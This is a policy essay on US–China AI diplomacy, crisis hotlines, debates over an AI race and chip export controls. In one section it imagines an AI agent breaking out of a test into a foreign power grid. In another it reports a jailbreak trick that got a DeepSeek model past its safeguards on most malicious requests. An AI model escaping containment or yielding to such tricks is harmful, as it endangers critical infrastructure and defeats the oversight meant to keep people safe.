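The 2026 dialogue came directly out of the trade negotiations, so the case for crediting Track II is weaker than it was for Lima. Experts may still have supplied ideas or reassured officials that the other side would take the talks seriously. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. They work for the Institute for Security and Technology, which Founders Pledge had paid a year earlier to plan US–China dialogues on AGI. The institute was therefore working on the problem in advance, but so were many others.

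### A hotline that nobody answers

The United States and China have already seen communication channels fail in a crisis. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the American crew to make an emergency landing on the island. The American ambassador spent many hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials, who did not take his calls.

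The defence ministries set up a direct telephone line in 2008, which American leaders used during the war scare of 2020. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and China refused. Its defence ministry said the United States had not created the proper atmosphere for a conversation. China had also cancelled several regular military talks in August 2022 in protest at House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It agreed to resume them when Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

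The telephone equipment was not the problem in any of these cases. Part of the difficulty is that a Chinese officer who picks up the phone may have no authority to speak until political leaders have decided what to say. China also has reasons to be hard to reach. American commanders might fly and sail closer to China if they knew they could always talk their way out of an accident, and refusing to talk is an easy way to protest.

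The incident channel for AI could have all these problems, as well as a split between technical knowledge and authority. Suppose an American AI agent broke out of a test and got into a Chinese power company's computers, and Washington called to say it was an accident. The person who took the call would need to find someone who could judge whether that was technically plausible and someone who could stop the Chinese military from treating it as an attack. Asia Society argues that in both countries the people with technical knowledge are usually not the ones with authority.

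In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but can't control their release. The White House pushed out its new head in April 2026, four days after he started. The Treasury, which leads the talks, has a small staff for the job and doesn't normally have a major role in AI. China's nearest equivalent to the American centre is a network of institutes, only some of which test models. Huxiu adds that China hasn't said clearly who would run its side of the line, and that the two sides haven't settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough.

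Asia Society suggests that talks start with misuse by third parties, because neither government wants terrorists to get help with nuclear or biological weapons. The US Department of Energy has been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in secret facilities since April 2024, so it has officials who understand the subject. Regular exchanges on this shared problem might give both sides practice in answering each other's calls, but they would not remove China's reasons for refusing to answer after a clash near Taiwan.

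### Three conflicts that weren't about AI

India and Pakistan used their military hotline to agree to a ceasefire in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 civilians in Indian-administered Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed countries fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's head of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that day. Both sides reported violations within hours, but the ceasefire held.

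Officers on the two sides usually speak on this line every week, so the call followed a familiar routine. American officials had also been calling both governments, and Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. Nobody can say how much each effort contributed, and sceptics would add that both countries were probably ready to stop. Even so, they could stop within hours because the right people could reach each other. A dialogue between American and Chinese experts on advanced AI would have offered almost nothing, although the fighting involved many drones. Mediators, a line between the two armies, and foreign ministers whom both governments would listen to were all more useful.

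New START also shows the limits of general diplomacy. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each and allowed them to inspect each other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year. The treaty expired in February 2026.

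The United States and Russia had experts, meetings, ideas and more than fifty years of practice at negotiating nuclear arms treaties, and unofficial talks between Americans and Russians continued. But the two countries did not both want an agreement, so this is the sceptics' best case. General diplomacy could still achieve smaller things, such as exchanging data on warheads or preserving inspection methods until a government wants them again. Under a 1988 agreement, the two countries also notify each other before test launches of long-range missiles, and Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so. An agreement on AI and human control would replace none of this, because a country could keep a human in charge of every launch and still build thousands more warheads.

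During the war in Ukraine, diplomacy achieved more on narrow subjects than on the war itself. The American and Russian militaries opened a communication line in March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes. That November, CIA director William Burns met the head of Russian foreign intelligence in Turkey to warn him about the consequences of using nuclear weapons. Turkey and the United Nations arranged a deal that let Ukraine export nearly 33 million tonnes of food through the Black Sea before Russia withdrew from the deal in July 2023. Other mediators helped arrange prisoner exchanges.

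None of these arrangements ended the war, and Russia might have held back from using nuclear weapons even without Burns's warning, since its leaders had other reasons to, including pressure from China and India. But the arrangements did address dangers and shortages, and they depended on people who knew Russia, Ukraine and Turkey. Someone who had spent the previous five years building a US–China dialogue on AI safety would have had few of the contacts needed.

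### Whether AI opened doors

AI has probably given American and Chinese officials a way to meet when nuclear talks were blocked. The Lima statement is the clearest example. The September 2026 texts also support this. They set up a dialogue on AI and gave it a date, but the eight points don't mention the two countries' own nuclear arsenals.

China has a fairly obvious reason to prefer talks on AI to talks on nuclear arsenals. The United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China, and Beijing has long said that the countries with the largest arsenals should reduce them first. In talks about warhead numbers, China would start as the weaker side and would have to reveal how much weaker it is. The two countries are much closer to equal in AI, which makes it easier for them to make the same promise to each other. Huxiu cites a 2026 Stanford University index in which the best American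 model was 39 rating points ahead of the best Chinese one, which means users would prefer the American model's answer only about 55 percent of the time.

Talks on subjects other than AI have also been possible. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, their first such talks in almost five years, and the military memorandum came out of the same visit as the AI dialogue. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing told ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026) that the military contacts and crisis mechanisms seemed intended to make relations more durable. He was describing the whole package, of which AI was one part.

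Older disputes could still end the talks that AI made possible. China suspended nuclear talks over arms sales to Taiwan and climate talks over a visit to the island, and there is no reason to think it would spare an AI dialogue. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) predicted that future meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts, which has been accurate so far. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. A signed memorandum between their armed forces would be more useful in a collision near Taiwan than another promise about AI, provided that each side took the other's calls.

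## Arguments over whether AI race talk makes war more likely

While diplomats were arranging US–China talks on AI in 2026, many American politicians and AI companies still described AI as a race that the United States had to win. Peace work aims to lower tension between rivals, while one influential school of AI strategy wants to keep the democracies well ahead of China. A funder can support both, but the two aims conflict if trying to get ahead frightens China or persuades it to start racing.

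### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a lead in AI in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his June 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He believes superintelligence will give its owner complete military dominance. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

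He thinks the leader could even disarm a nuclear rival by using better sensors to find submarines and millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence implies the opposite. If Fearon is right, the United States has less reason to fear coming second.

Aschenbrenner also wants a lead because it would allow time for safety work. A country two months ahead could not pause without risking its lead, while one two years ahead could "cash in" six months of it to check that its AI was safe. He doesn't expect a treaty to provide that time. During the Cold War, each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so cheating by building a few more gained little. With AI, a few months of secret work could be decisive. He would instead have the United States wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in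 its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar "entente" in an essay the same year. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to countries that supported it. It would continue until even its worst adversaries were better off accepting the same offer than competing.

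Anthropic's *2028* (2026) favours a US lead over China in AI of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic thinks a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate. It supports safety talks with China and thinks they are most productive when the United States is far ahead. It cites weak safety practices in China, where only 3 of 13 leading AI companies had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In one American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Those figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policy because it competes with the companies it wants to hold back.

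The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman partly supports the argument about time. The leader's safety level in that model is its lead divided by enmity, so a larger lead makes it more careful only if enmity doesn't rise as well:

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20 percent |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 47 percent |
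| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60 percent |

If enmity doubles along with the lead, the chance of disaster does not change. Cutting off a rival's chips is more likely to raise enmity than gaining a lead through better research, which might not change it much.

### A suicide race

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, replied to Amodei and Aschenbrenner in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In an ordinary arms race, the winner ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects someone to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, in which case both countries would lose. He adds that if the West races, China almost certainly will too.

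Tegmark would develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific purposes, at full speed under national safety standards like those for medicines and aircraft. Developers could not build AGI until they had quantified the risk and shown that it was low enough. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, and to coordinate later. This plan works only if both governments agree that AGI is uncontrollable. Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that losing control is possible but expect to avoid it, and a government that shared their confidence would have no selfish reason to wait. One commenter on Tegmark's essay argued that the solution was an agreement between the countries, which is harder than one country choosing not to race.

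Another commenter thought the real disagreement was about whether losing control of AI is a bigger danger than permanent authoritarian rule. To use invented numbers, if the two are equally bad, pushing for a lead might raise the risk of losing control from 10 to 25 percent but halve the risk of permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who put the risk of authoritarian rule at 50 percent would then see the total risk fall from 60 to 50 percent and should favour the push, while someone who put it at 15 percent would see the total rise from 25 to 32.5 percent. This leaves out war, and another ten percentage points of risk from a catastrophic war would cancel the first person's gain.

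The risk of war is the weak point of Aschenbrenner's plan. He would offer China a deal once the United States was clearly about to win, which is when China had the strongest reason to attack in the bargaining example. He acknowledges the danger in Situational Awareness, writing that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous", at least at first, and that there is a real chance AGI will arrive during a world war. The deal is partly meant to prevent a last desperate attack. But it depends on an American promise not to interfere in China, and he doesn't explain how China could enforce that promise after losing the race.

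Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar objection in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They say Aschenbrenner assumes that China won't attack before the United States reaches superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate China's government or overthrow it without unacceptable harm. He also assumes that an American government would use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would, and they warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

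Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum object that making the United States secure is different from making the world secure. *Against Aschenbrenner* draws on Nathan Sears's argument that governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they treated them as matters of national defence rather than as threats to humanity. Dominance also achieves less than its supporters hope. The United States had no serious rival in the 1990s but couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998.

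### What is known about China's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, goes further and doubts that the race exists. In a 2025 study, he concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies. They found that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent.

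China's published plans mostly support him. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which one of his co-authors wrote, says the government's main AI strategy is about spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term for general AI is also closer to "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely useful technology more than a machine that surpasses people.

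China's use of its computing power is better evidence than its published plans, which would not reveal a secret project. Transformer reports no concerted government effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI at scale would need to do. Such an effort would be hard to hide completely.

However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Anthropic points out that Beijing has spent tens of billions of dollars on AI and chips, and that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to overtake the American one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, because China can compete hard for better AI and its military uses without a crash programme to reach AGI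 first.

Aschenbrenner predicted that China would make an extraordinary effort once its leaders "woke up" to AGI, so evidence that it isn't racing yet can't refute him. But it suggests the US and Chinese governments still have time to reach some agreement before China starts racing.

### Whether race talk fulfils itself

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. When one country speeds up its AI work to protect itself, the other sees a threat and does the same, and each takes the other's response as proof that the race was already real. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma.

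For race talk to cause a war in this way, four things would have to happen. Chinese leaders would have to take it seriously. They would have to respond with a threatening move they wouldn't otherwise have made, and American leaders would have to respond in kind. Finally, these actions would have to increase the military danger, since two countries can spend enormous sums competing without coming any closer to war. If each step had an even chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent.

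A little evidence supports the first step. In July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai, the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the conference, recalled a Chinese participant saying that the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes a believable way for American rhetoric to weaken the people in China whom safety advocates most want to help.

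The critics' own research counts against the second step. American companies and officials have talked about an AI race since 2017, but the critics say that nine years later China still isn't racing to AGI. Supporters of the theory can reply that talk of AGI as a decisive weapon is much newer, and that China may need time to respond. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. But China's statements have also prompted American race talk, since the American alarm of 2017 was a response to China's announcement that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030.

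Talk that convinces Beijing that an American superintelligence is close and would be decisive may be more dangerous than general talk of competition. Rendall and colleagues think that most policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that this makes a preventive war less likely. If so, anyone who persuades policymakers to take superintelligence seriously could raise the risk of war, even someone who opposes the race and only wants to warn about losing control of AI. But the same warnings could also give both governments a reason to cooperate on safety, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

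Studies of rhetoric are much better at showing who claims there is an AI race, and what they hope to gain, than at showing whether such claims make war more likely. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both a Republican and a Democratic senator on the need to beat China at AI. These cases show that talk of a race is useful to companies that want money or less regulation. They don't show that the talk is false, since a company can profit from a true warning, and they provide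 even less evidence about its effect on the risk of war.

The absence of a US–China war so far is also weak evidence about the effect of race talk. If race talk had raised the risk of war from 1 to 1.5 percent a year, the chance of four years without one would have fallen only from 96 to 94 percent. Interviews with Chinese officials about why they changed a policy would be more informative. A survey experiment could describe AI as a race to some people and as a shared danger to others, then ask both groups whether they would support a treaty. That would measure opinion, which is only indirect evidence about decisions to go to war.

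### Chip export controls since 2022

Export controls are a better test than speeches, because they put the idea of a race into practice. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them in order to slow Chinese AI, partly because officials feared that whoever reached AGI first would gain a lasting advantage. It later issued a rule limiting access to American AI technology in countries around the world.

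The Trump administration still spoke of an AI race but changed the goal. Its AI adviser David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and he would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips than give China a reason to build its own. In 2025 the administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 AI chip to China, which angered many national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

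That summer, China summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chips, which the company denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) expected China to push harder for self-sufficiency. The United States later also allowed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 under certain conditions. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that Washington had repeatedly loosened the controls, and took this as a sign that it was not consistently racing. Dubach points out in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that the loosening also departs from what Aschenbrenner expected.

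The controls have clearly limited China's supply of computing power. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese AI companies have also said that a chip shortage is holding them back. In May 2025, another UTS (2025) article called Huawei's Ascend 910C comparable to the best American chips. Both the shortage and the article's claim can be real, because Huawei can design good chips and still be unable to make enough of them.

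But the controls have not produced a large lead. Anthropic calls them "incredibly successful", yet puts the best American models only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, which it blames on loopholes. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The controls don't prevent this because they cover sales, not remote use. Chinese companies also train their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic has accused three of them of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fake accounts.

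Arbel and Tokson think such leaks are normal in AI. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, in September 2024 without explaining its methods. DeepSeek had a rival model four months later because it knew the approach worked. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technologies leak slowly, such as stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines. Controls on chips and chipmaking machines should therefore stay effective longer than secrecy about ideas. But four years of these controls have not given the United States the two-year margin for safety that Aschenbrenner wanted.

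The controls' effect on relations is harder to judge, and the three sources here offer only predictions. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China will look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also argues that treating AI as winner-takes-all raises the risk of conflict over Taiwan. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely.

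Official talks broke down over Taiwan in 2022 and 2024, and the first breakdown came two months before the controls began. In 2026 China agreed to an AI dialogue while controls were still in force. The clearest damage has been to contact between researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, which made cooperation on AI harder.

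The controls could also affect Taiwan by changing what China would lose in a war. Suppose, in the earlier bargaining example, China would lose 33 points in a war, 5 of them from losing chips made in Taiwan. Attacking would be worth 17 points and waiting 19, so China would wait. If the United States had already cut off those chips, China would lose only 28 points in a war, so attacking would be worth 22 and China would attack. By this reasoning, keeping China dependent on foreign chips helps keep the peace, but it also shrinks the lead that Anthropic wants for safety. The 5 points are invented, and a government that sees Taiwan as a matter of national honour may not give chips much weight.

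### Two opposite charges against effective altruists

In 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* accused the effective altruism movement of using its access to the Biden White House to promote a hostile policy toward China. The left-wing magazine argued that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, had carefully directed the 2022 export controls. Former CSET staff in the White House had written at length about using export rules to slow Chinese AI.

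According to Transformer, WIRED traced the main work on the chip export controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Chhabra (2025) later told a Senate committee, on Anthropic's behalf, that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. He thought the Biden administration had acted too slowly.

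It is less clear whether the controls depended on effective altruists. A national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and the policy had support in both parties. Matheny worked for that commission too, so its advice wasn't entirely independent of effective altruist circles. Jacobin's claim that effective altruists had influence is therefore fairly well supported. Its claim that this influence increased tension depends on how much the controls harmed US–China relations, which nobody has measured.

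The opposite charge came from the right the following year. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform compared effective altruists to hippies who wanted the United States to give up its nuclear weapons. He pointed to the movement's concern for people everywhere, its funding of congressional staff and its support for licensing AI companies. He argued that such rules would slow American companies while China surged ahead.

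They might, depending on how the rules were written, but only as a side effect. Erwin doesn't quote any effective altruist who wants China to win, and many people in or close to the movement have worked to prevent that. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* contains the opposite complaint, from someone who no longer identifies as an effective altruist because most of the movement's money and influence seemed to support racing to superintelligence "safely". This is only one person's impression, but it is hard to reconcile with Erwin's description.

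The movement has no single policy on China, though both critics write as if it did. Tegmark's allies and Amodei's disagree about whether to race, and the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has supported people on both sides. It funded CSET, whose former staff helped design the chip controls, and it is the main funder of Transformer, which argues that the race with China is largely a story told by Silicon Valley.
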